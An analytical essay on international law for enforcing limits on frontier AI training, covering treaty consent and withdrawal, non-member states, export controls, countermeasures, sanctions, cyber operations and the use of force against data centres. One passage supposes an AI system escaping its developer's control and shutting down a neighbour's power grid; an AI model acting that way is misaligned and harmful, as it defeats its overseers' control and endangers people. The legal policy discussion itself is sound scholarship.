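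In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no law or public debt should last longer than that. Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year agreement, well within Jefferson's nineteen years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the members then couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

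As secretary of state in 1793, Jefferson took a different view of treaties. He advised President Washington that America's treaties with France had survived the overthrow of the French king, because the two nations had made them and both nations still existed. Without such a rule, no state could rely on another's promise beyond the next election. Later governments also inherit the benefits of an agreement, since the other members continue to restrain themselves. And a new government that chooses to stay can reasonably be said to have consented for itself, but only if withdrawal is a realistic option.

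### Consent given under pressure

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains the main rules on how states make and end treaties. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. German leaders used both kinds of coercion against Czechoslovakia in March 1939. They kept its president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin through the night and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed his country over to Germany.

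Neither article mentions economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the Convention, nineteen states proposed that "force" in Article 52 should include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that joins an AI agreement because it can't otherwise buy chips has therefore given legally valid consent.

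MIRI expects members to put a good deal of pressure on other states to join. Members would offer poorer countries technical help and access to their computing clusters. They would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out, restrict those states' access to raw materials and, if necessary, impose economic sanctions. The draft treaty also exposes states outside it to "Protective Actions", which could include attacks on their data centres. A state that gave up advanced AI could stay outside without much fear of attack. But if a state with its own data centres signed because the coalition had threatened to destroy them, the treaty might be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the UN Charter allowed the threat.

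Philosophers disagree about whether promises made out of fear are binding. Hobbes thought they were where there is no government. He argued that if I promise a ransom in return for my life, I have received what I bargained for and owe the money. Locke held that a promise extorted by unjust force binds nobody. Hobbes's view has the practical advantage of allowing defeated states to make peace, but it would also let a coalition obtain binding consent by frightening states into signing.

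Cuba's experience supports Locke. American troops occupied the island after the war with Spain in 1898, and Congress refused to withdraw them until Cuba added the Platt Amendment to its constitution, which gave the United States a right to intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a stable government. A divided Cuban convention accepted the amendment in 1901, and American forces occupied the country again from 1906 to 1909. Cuba had consented to intervention, but it did so under American occupation. Consent best justifies enforcement when the state could have refused and remained tolerably well off.

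### Leaving an agreement

The state in the exit case gave six months' notice, complied during that time and exceeded the cap only afterwards. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty if it follows the treaty's own terms or if all the other parties agree. This state followed the terms, so the cap no longer binds it. The other members have to accept the withdrawal because they consented to a cap that any of them could leave.

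If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 generally prevents a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 62 also allows withdrawal, in narrow cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, must undermine an essential basis of their consent, and must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that a state might rely on this article if a non-member came close to overtaking the members in AI. But that argument would probably fail, because anyone drafting an AI limit today foresees that possibility.

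Arms control treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. The words "if it decides" leave the judgment mainly to the departing state. In December 2001 the United States invoked a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Russia called this a mistake but did not claim it was illegal.

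For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest data centre so far took to build. If a non-member got enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, a member that saw this happening could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues instead want twelve months, to let the other members make sure that the departing state can't build anything dangerous. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions.

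Under these terms, leaving the agreement would largely become another form of breach. A state must give up the chips while it is still a member, so keeping them would break a promise. The drafters also mention more direct methods, such as the United States and China placing kill switches in each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Agreeing to such a device would be like Anna giving Ben a spare key to her car.

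The claim that consent continues after withdrawal is harder to defend. Some treaty obligations do outlast membership; the Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. But that obligation lasts for a fixed period and at worst costs the state money. The MIRI draft would expose a former member to force indefinitely, under an agreement that the two Council members could keep amending after that state left. And if a state must surrender its AI industry to leave, its decision to stay is weak evidence that it still agrees.

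The invented agreement contains none of these terms. The state in the exit case could therefore keep the chips it had bought from other members, unless the sales contracts required it to return them. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to insist on such a requirement. Chip exporters could do the same, which would give them a claim to the chips based on the buyer's consent.

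### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, and the following year they asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the notice in June after talks with the United States, one day before the period ended. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the original notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

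Governments still disagree about whether North Korea ever left the treaty. Some think it had to give a new three months' notice, and others doubt that a state can leave a treaty it is already violating. Finke writes at one point that the United Nations rejects the withdrawal and at another that many parties to the treaty do. The second description is safer, because the parties have avoided a formal decision. Instead, the chairs of their meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate in their custody.

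The dispute matters less than it seems. If the withdrawal was valid, the NPT no longer barred North Korea from building weapons, but North Korea was still responsible for its breaches as a member, because leaving a treaty doesn't cancel them. Its case therefore combines features of breach and exit. The invented state that gave notice has a better record because it complied until the day it left.

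Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from an agreement. In Resolution 1718, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and retract its withdrawal from the NPT. But North Korea had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the United Nations in 1991. The sanctions rested on that consent, not on the NPT, and the resolution didn't authorise force. The precedent supports going to the Security Council about a state that has left an AI agreement, but gives little support for letting any party to the agreement attack that state. The Council also couldn't have acted this way against one of its own permanent members.

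### States that never join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The state in the outsider case therefore can't violate the sixty members' cap, even with a run ten times as large. Article XII of the MIRI draft permits action against non-parties that develop superintelligence "in violation of" other articles, but a non-party has accepted none of those articles, so it can't violate them.

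The members can still make promises to each other about the outsider. An agreement not to sell it chips restricts only the members, and so does a promise not to retaliate for a Protective Action. If one member bombed the outsider's data centre, the other members couldn't object, but the outsider, which has given up no rights, could treat the bombing as an act of war. A member that had promised to defend the outsider would then have to break either that promise or its promise not to retaliate.

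The NPT gives some idea of how states treat countries that never join a treaty. India and Pakistan never joined, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join, but it didn't accuse them of breaking the NPT. For decades the main suppliers of nuclear technology refused most nuclear trade with India, but in 2008 they made an exception for it, although it still hadn't joined. The suppliers could withhold their goods without India's consent, so they were also free to change their policy.

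An outsider can also accept obligations without becoming a member. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but can't join most treaties, because few countries recognise it as a state. It says it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The members would then have Taiwan's real consent, but only to the obligations it had accepted.

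### Preventing harm without consent

If a state refuses to join any agreement, the members need a reason for acting against it that doesn't depend on its consent. The most obvious reason is the danger it poses to others, which can justify stopping it even if it never accepted the rules. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's caution.

This argument justifies stopping only dangerous training runs, and a run above the cap is not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their cap low because, they say, nobody knows how large a run has to be before it becomes dangerous. They also treat any unauthorised run above it as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members can accept that presumption, just as drivers accept a speed limit even though some of them could safely go faster. The outsider has not accepted it, so the members would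 have to show that its particular run is dangerous. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, but that estimate is for AI development in general, not for one run.

The members could correctly reply that any workable limit has to rely on a proxy, but that means they would be enforcing a cautious guess against a state that had no part in making it. They would be in a stronger position if they had offered that state a say in setting the limit.

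### Fairness to those who restrain themselves

Another argument is that outsiders take advantage of the members' restraint. The members give up profitable research and pay for inspections. The outsider benefits from a safer world without sharing these costs, and MIRI points out that the outsider's firms could undercut the members' firms and hire away their researchers. In a 1955 essay, Hart argued for the general principle that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint.

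Nozick thought this principle would let people impose obligations on anyone they chose to benefit. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day to entertain the street. If you have enjoyed the broadcasts but never asked for them, he thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. A state that never joined the agreement could likewise argue that benefiting from the members' restraint doesn't oblige it to limit its own AI development.

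The American political philosopher George Klosko answered that some benefits, such as national defence, are so important that almost everyone must want them. In his view, people can fairly owe a share of the burden even if they never asked for the benefit. Protection from a lethal superintelligence would surely count, if the danger is real. But Klosko also required the burden to be fairly shared, which gives the outsider its best objection. If it is asked to stop while far behind members that built their largest systems first, it can reasonably say that equal restraint from now on would burden it more than them.

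Even if a state outside the agreement owes something, it might be able to pay by helping to fund inspections. Fairness is a good argument for keeping the outsider away from the members' computing clusters, because people who run a joint enterprise may exclude those who won't contribute. It is a much weaker argument for destroying what the outsider has built for itself.

### Duties owed to all states

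Some obligations bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice said that states owe certain duties to the international community as a whole, and gave the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples. If the duty not to build superintelligence were one of these, every state would have a legal interest in a training run by a state outside the agreement.

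No court has recognised such a duty. A new rule of customary law can grow out of a treaty, but only with widespread support, including from the states it affects most. Sixty members are fewer than a third of the world's states, and a country with its own chip factory and a large AI developer is among those most affected. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can generally stay exempt from it. Even where a duty is owed to everyone, a breach gives other states a right to complain or bring a case, but not automatically a right to use force.

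A state that never joins the agreement is still bound by the older duty not to cause serious harm across borders. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The duty requires reasonable care, so it doesn't set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must assess the risk before it allows an industrial project that may do significant harm in another country. No court has yet applied this rule to AI. If it does apply, other states could demand a serious safety assessment before the outsider's training run begins, even though the outsider never agreed to the cap or to inspections by members.

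## Pressure short of force

When a government refuses a demand for a safety assessment, as the one in the breach case refuses inspectors, other states can put pressure on it without using force. How far they may go depends on whether it has broken an obligation to them. Suppose Anna won't repay Ben. He can stop lending her his lawnmower, because he never had to lend it. But if he keeps a bicycle she lent him, he wrongs her too, and a court would tell him to return it and sue for the money. States often have no court to go to, so international law sometimes lets a wronged state suspend an obligation it owes to the state that wronged it.

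### Retorsion

*Countermeasures*, a commentary by the UN's International Law Commission, defines retorsion as "unfriendly" conduct that breaks none of the acting state's international obligations. Examples include restricting diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo and ending voluntary aid. A state can use retorsion whatever its motives, even if the target has done nothing wrong. Members of an AI agreement can therefore use it in all three invented cases.

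It can be hard to tell whether a measure breaks an obligation. A chip company can usually choose its customers, but most states are bound by the rules of the WTO. Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally prohibits bans on exports as well as imports. A government that stops chip sales to another WTO member therefore needs an exception. The obvious one is Article XXI, which in certain circumstances lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. These circumstances include trade that supplies armed forces and an "emergency in international relations".

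The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether this exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, but left the choice of response largely to the state. A coalition could probably show an emergency more easily in the breach case, where a government is hiding a site and turning inspectors away, than in the outsider case, where everything is public and experts disagree about the danger.

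The coalition could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO granted one to states that had agreed to trade rough diamonds only with members of a certification scheme meant to stop rebels from using diamonds to fund wars. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states that haven't joined, but exempts those that show they are meeting the same limits. If the AI agreement had a similar clause, the outsider could keep buying chips without joining, as long as it stayed within the cap.

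### American export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. Smugglers bring in some of the chips. According to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, a US indictment alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real machines had gone to China. Other developers rent computing power in South-East Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

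A rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 requires American licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and makes data-centre operators check their customers more closely. The government wants to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026). The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

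China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. China had already filed a WTO complaint about the original controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. Even if a panel sided with China, the United States could stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's paralysed Appellate Body.

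The controls show how much pressure one state can apply alone when its companies dominate a market, but they are a poor model for enforcing an agreement. China never promised to limit its AI development, and Washington hasn't named a limit that China could accept in return for chips. The November rule also burdens companies in five countries whose governments haven't been accused of any wrongdoing.

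Even an ally has suspected the United States of protecting its own lead in AI. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI commission objected to President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The order required reports on large training runs and checks on foreign cloud customers. The commission thought the order helped in "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". A coalition could partly answer this complaint by stating what a country must do to regain access to chips, and by holding its own companies to the same limit.

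### Suspending the agreement

If one party commits a material breach of a treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the others to suspend it. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Turning inspectors away would probably qualify, because members can't rely on a cap on training runs if nobody can check it. If so, the other members could suspend the treaty without proving how large the training run was.

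Under Article 60, the fifty-nine other members can, if they all agree, suspend the agreement either between themselves and the offender or among all members. A member specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes every member's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might, any member can suspend its own obligations.

Suspending an AI cap in response to a violation could make things worse, since a member that suspended it could start a large training run of its own. Suspending only the offender's benefits makes more sense, but the invented agreement offers few benefits beyond the other members' restraint and the chance to inspect them. Its drafters could give members more to lose by promising them chip supplies or access to shared computing clusters.

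Suspension is also slow. The Convention requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and the training run takes a hundred days. If the members gave notice on the day the run began, the run would have little more than a week left when the suspension took effect. In the exit and outsider cases, the members have nothing to suspend, because the target has no rights under the agreement.

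### Countermeasures

A state that suspends a treaty no longer has to perform it, whereas a state that takes a countermeasure still has its obligation but is temporarily excused from performing it. That obligation doesn't have to come from the treaty that the target broke. Members could therefore respond to a breach of the AI agreement by closing their airports to the offender's airline, in violation of an aviation treaty, while still keeping to the AI agreement's cap themselves.

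Article 22 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Act* (2001) provides the excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 restrict it. The Articles are not a treaty, but states generally accept that the rules on countermeasures reflect customary law, according to Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others* (2024), although some dispute the requirements of notice and negotiation. The main conditions are:

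- The target has already broken an obligation to the state taking the measure.
- That state has called on the target to comply, announced the measure and offered to negotiate. It may skip the announcement if it must act urgently to preserve its rights.
- It aims to make the target stop the violation or repair the damage, and not to punish it.
- The measure is proportionate to the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights involved.
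- The measure is reversible as far as possible, and ends once the target complies.
- It involves no force or threat of force, and respects fundamental human rights and the inviolability of diplomats.

Proportionality doesn't require an exact match. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller plane in London on its route from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, a more expensive penalty for the French. A tribunal accepted this, because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered to American aviation agreements with many other countries.

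Hungary abandoned a dam project that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, so Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted the river in 1992. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

If a member refused inspectors, the other members could argue that the refusal threatens the whole agreement and justifies more than a token response. They would struggle to defend cutting off all trade if withholding chips might be enough to get the site opened. They would also have to promise to resume sales once the inspectors were inside. A permanent ban would look like punishment, although it might still be lawful as retorsion.

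If the training run finished before the pressure worked, the members could continue their countermeasures to obtain reparation. Reparation can include restoring the situation that existed before the breach, so they could demand that the state delete the new model, though they could never be sure it hadn't kept a copy.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a countermeasure can excuse a violation of WTO rules. The WTO has its own procedure for authorising retaliation, which may exclude any other. If it does, a government that bans chip exports needs the security exception or a waiver even when the target has plainly broken the AI agreement.

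### Who counts as injured

Under Article 49, only an injured state may take countermeasures. A breach injures a state if the obligation was owed to that state individually, or if it was owed to a group and the breach specially affects that state. A breach also injures all the other parties if it radically changes their position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because each state gives up its weapons on condition that the others do too.

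An AI limit resembles a disarmament treaty if members hold back only because their rivals do. A secret training run then injures all fifty-nine other members, and each can respond. But a member that thinks large runs could kill everyone has reason to keep to the cap even when another member cheats. In that case the cap looks more like a rule that protects everyone than a bargain, and the cheating state could argue that it hasn't injured the other members, so they can't respond. It would be odd if states lost a remedy because they took the danger more seriously. The drafters could prevent this argument by stating in the agreement that any breach injures every member.

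The problem is harder for duties owed to the whole world, such as the ban on genocide. Article 54 preserves every state's right to take "lawful measures" against a violator. The Commission chose that phrase to leave open whether the measures include countermeasures. By Jackson and Paddeu's count, when the Commission consulted governments in 2000 and 2001, six favoured a right to take countermeasures in such cases and thirteen, including China, Russia, Japan and Mexico, opposed it.

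Some states had already acted as if they had the right. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish or Soviet airlines without following the suspension procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights without giving the twelve months' notice it owed, and said that President Slobodan Milošević's government had lost the right to insist on that notice because of his human rights record.

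Several scholars argue that cases like these, together with later sanctions on countries such as Syria and Russia, have established a right under customary law. Jackson and Paddeu are more doubtful, because some of the measures may not have broken any obligation, and the states taking them were mostly Western and rarely called them countermeasures. Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland, Italy and Poland now endorse the right, while Canada, China and France reject it. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that "the law remains uncertain". China's view matters a great deal because it would be either a leading member of an AI agreement or one of its most likely targets.

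Article 54 leaves open whether a state with only a general interest in an obligation may take countermeasures, which is awkward for a limit meant to protect everyone. If an AI system damages a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour is plainly the injured state. But a training run that threatens the whole world equally affects no state specially, so each may have only a general interest, and the remedy would be less clear even though the danger is greater.

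An injured state may also be too weak to respond itself, and might ask the United States, for example, to freeze the offender's assets on its behalf. EJIL: Talk!'s *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law* distinguishes such a request from a claim to enforce duties owed to everyone, although people call both "collective countermeasures". Jackson and Paddeu find that international law currently gives no basis for acting as a proxy. The United States could lend the injured state a cyber unit, but the unit's acts would count as the injured state's own only if that state had exclusive control of it, which powerful states rarely give up.

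A wider right to take countermeasures would let more states defend a small country wronged by its neighbour, but it would also give more states a pretext for punishing that small country. Strong states have often used trivial claims as an excuse for reprisals against weak ones, and Brazil told the UN in 1992 that recognising countermeasures would make states even less equal.

### A wrong without a treaty

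A state that has left the agreement or never joined it has broken no promise, so countermeasures against it would be lawful only if it had breached some other obligation under international law. The best candidate is the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm.

Under the Commission's Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. Other states would therefore have to wait to take countermeasures until the AI system had done serious damage, which they might not survive. The duty to assess a risk beforehand avoids this problem. If a government lets a huge training run start without a serious safety assessment, it may already be in breach, and the states at risk could take countermeasures until it produces one.

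The members could not use this argument to demand that the state obey the cap. If the government carefully assessed the run and honestly concluded that it was safe, it would have done much of what the duty requires, even if foreign experts disagreed. The members would also have to accept similar demands about their own runs below the cap.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers AI. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm include activities with a small chance of disaster, which would suit AI. But they apply to harm from an activity's physical consequences, such as fumes from a smelter or water from a burst dam. An AI system that shut down a foreign power grid would have physical effects, but it would cause them through computer networks and perhaps its users' decisions.

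In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states must take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that they owe this duty to everyone. The opinion gives some support to those who argue for a broader duty, because a dangerous AI system might spread around the world wherever it comes from, as greenhouse gases do. However, the Court could rely on a scientific consensus about climate change, and AI experts have reached no such consensus. A duty owed to everyone would also raise again the dispute over whether uninjured states may take countermeasures.

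### Chips, cloud access and chip-making equipment

In all three cases, members can refuse to supply chips, rented computing power or chip-making equipment if trade law allows it. A ban on chips would put more pressure on the state in the exit case than on the outsider, which has its own chip factory.

A ban on equipment might hurt the outsider more. If its factory uses foreign machines, it needs spare parts and engineers from the companies that made them. Without them, production could fall over months or years, too late to affect the hundred-day run but in time to hinder the next one.

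Cloud providers can close a customer's account in minutes, but the three training runs use chips that the states own, so closing accounts would only stop the states from renting extra capacity. In the breach case, the developer works in secret and might rent through front companies, so providers would need to know who their customers really are.

### Frozen assets

When a state freezes another government's bank accounts, that government still owns the money but can't spend it. If a state breaches the agreement, members could freeze its assets as a countermeasure, without notice if necessary, since a warning would give it time to move the money.

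In the exit and outsider cases, a freeze is lawful only if it breaks no obligation, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. Some say it violates the immunity that protects a state's property abroad. Others reply that this immunity may not cover a freeze ordered by a government rather than a court. If it doesn't, members could freeze the assets as retorsion. Confiscating the assets is harder to justify because it is meant to be permanent.

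Targeting the developer's own money raises a different problem, because a company can have treaty rights separate from its government's. Mexico once taxed drinks containing a sweetener that American companies produced, and defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008 an arbitral tribunal held that Mexico could not use a wrong by the United States to excuse violating an American company's own rights as an investor.

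### Non-destructive cyber operations

The members' hackers could lock the operators out of the software that runs the training job and keep a key that would restart it. This would not damage the chips, and the job could resume from its last saved copy, so the members could reverse almost everything except the delay. Many governments would still regard the operation as a violation of sovereignty, though Britain doubts that sovereignty by itself creates a rule against such operations in cyberspace. The members would be wise to make sure they could justify it as a countermeasure.

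If the state has breached the agreement, the members might be able to justify using the malware. Their case would be less risky if it relied on the state's refusal to admit inspectors rather than on their estimate of the training run's size. The malware would also have to stay inside the site, because one state's breach doesn't excuse violating another state's rights. Advance notice would let the operators disconnect their machines, so the members would probably claim urgency to justify giving none.

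In the exit and outsider cases, the members could justify the operation as a countermeasure only if the state had broken some other duty. The missing safety assessment might count as such a breach, but it would be a very weak justification for hacking a nuclear-armed state. That state might not be able to tell whether the intruders were after its training software or its weapons.

### Sanctions and the people who did not decide

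The UN embargo on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the best-known example of sanctions that hurt people who had no part in their government's decisions. Most Iraqis depended on food rations for years, while Saddam Hussein's circle made money from smuggling. Researchers later concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures in a 1999 survey, which suggested that half a million more young children had died than would have died if earlier improvements in health had continued.

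The American philosopher Joy Gordon compared sanctions like these to a siege. An army that surrounds a city usually starves the poor, the sick and the very young before the soldiers, and the rulers last. An air strike on a barracks at least kills people who are legitimate targets in war. On this view, economic pressure is not necessarily gentler than military force.

Defenders of sanctions answer that governments can tighten them gradually, exempt food and medicine, and lift them if the target complies or turns out to be innocent, whereas a bombing can't be undone. Sanctions also leave the two governments at peace, which matters most in the exit case. These are good reasons to try sanctions before force, but they don't justify sanctions when the alternative is further negotiation. Sanctions that put little burden on the sender are also easy to start and forget, and the hardship they cause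 can continue for years after a government has stopped expecting results.

The comparison with a siege is weaker for an embargo on AI chips. A general embargo pressures a government largely by making its people's lives worse. If members withhold large numbers of chips, they deprive the developer of what it needs, which can work even if nobody else suffers. The training run in the invented cases needs about 290,000 chips. If members limited each foreign customer to 100 chips, the developer would need 2,900 front companies to get enough, while most hospitals could carry on as before.

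In 1997, the UN committee on economic and social rights distinguished pressure on a governing elite from suffering inflicted on a country's most vulnerable groups. That distinction is harder to maintain when restricting cloud access. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on foreign AI services, a ban on all such services could hurt millions of people. Members could respect the distinction by closing only the accounts large enough to help with a training run.

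If the coalition is right about the risk, the training run also endangers the target state's own citizens. The coalition can say it is protecting them, but the citizens never asked it to decide for them, and some may believe their own government when it says the run is safe.

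## Military force against AI facilities

Suppose the training run in the breach case has three weeks left. The members have stopped selling chips to the state, frozen its accounts and tried malware, but the government still refuses to admit inspectors. One member proposes bombing the data centre. It can't call the bombing a countermeasure, because countermeasures can't involve force, however serious the breach.

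### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The member's lawyers might argue that a short raid neither takes territory nor topples a government. Britain made a similar argument after its navy swept mines from Albanian waters in 1946, partly to collect evidence against Albania. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1949 and said that such interventions had led to serious abuses. By that reasoning, even a raid to seize the data centre's records would be unlawful.

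The UN Charter's ban on the use of force has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security. Customary law also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Other states may help defend the victim if it asks them to.

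Breaking a treaty is not on this list, so a state that breaks one is as well protected from force as a state that never joined. The right to self-defense under Article 51 depends on whether the training run is an armed attack or, on some readings, is about to lead to one.

### The *Caroline* and the dispute over imminence

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote to Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

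Lawyers disagree about whether this rule survived the Charter. Some read "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so a state must wait for the attack to begin. Many others, along with the American and British governments, accept pre-emptive force, which a state uses against an attack that is about to happen. A panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general took this view in 2004, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. Few governments openly claim a right to preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is not yet imminent.

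Some governments have instead broadened the meaning of "imminent". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction may give no visible warning, so the United States might have to act while the time and place of the attack were still uncertain. In 2017 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence that includes how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

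The last of these factors could matter a great deal for AI. An air strike can destroy a half-finished training run, but it can't destroy a finished model once someone has copied the weights to another site. The last chance to stop the system may therefore come well before it could hurt anyone. But a last chance to act is not evidence that an attack is coming, because the state training the model may not intend to use it against anyone.

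### Whether a training run can be an armed attack

A training run is computation carried out on a state's own territory, and it would be hard to classify as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that even supplying rebels with weapons did not qualify. In 2003 it rejected American claims of self-defence against Iran, partly because there was no adequate evidence that a missile and some mines in the Gulf had been aimed specifically at the United States. A training run that endangers every country would likewise not be aimed at a particular one.

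The argument for self-defence is stronger if the government intends to use the finished system as a weapon. Even then, other states would need evidence that it had decided to attack, as they would with any other weapon. The nuclear powers have built tens of thousands of warheads, and few lawyers think that this alone gave their rivals a right to bomb the factories.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control might shut down a neighbouring country's power grid and kill people. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of bombing. The developer's government would not have ordered this one, but some states, including the United States, claim a right to act against armed groups abroad when the local government is unwilling or unable to stop them. The *Caroline* was likewise helping private rebels, not the US government. Many states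 reject this claimed right even against armed groups, and it is unclear whether it could extend to software. Even if it did, it would allow force only once the system had attacked or was about to, and the coalition wants to strike before the system exists.

### When a state's survival is at stake

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. But, on the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven tie, the court also said it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's "very survival would be at stake". A supporter of strikes might argue that if survival could excuse using a nuclear weapon, it must also excuse bombing a data centre with conventional weapons.

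The opinion supports this argument less than it seems to, because it concerned which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself. Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, explains the difference by comparing two kinds of emergency in domestic law. If a man attacks you in the street, you may fight back within fixed limits, and a court can later decide whether you exceeded them. You may not kill fifty bystanders even if you would otherwise die. But if an armed threat endangers the whole nation, the law tends to let the government decide what is necessary, because the legal system won't survive unless the nation does.

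Dill argues that international law largely leaves a state under attack to decide what it is fighting for, how much harm its defence is worth and when to stop, but firmly limits when self-defence may begin by requiring an armed attack. If she is right, a threat to a state's survival may affect how much force it can use in self-defence, but doesn't make a training run an armed attack.

Dill says that international law depends on the survival of the community of states, but not on that of any one state. Someone who fears human extinction could extend this reasoning. A superintelligence that killed everyone would end both that community and the law, so perhaps the law should give way here too. But a nuclear war could also destroy much of the community of states. Dill objects to letting a threatened state judge for itself how much force is proportionate, because this could help a conflict to spread.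 The same objection applies to a state that bombs a nuclear power's data centre.

### Bombing a danger that nobody intended

The law of self-defence applies when there is an attacker, so the response to a shipwreck might be a better legal model for dealing with an AI accident. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began to spill oil. When attempts to refloat it failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain did not claim to be acting in self-defence, and no government protested.

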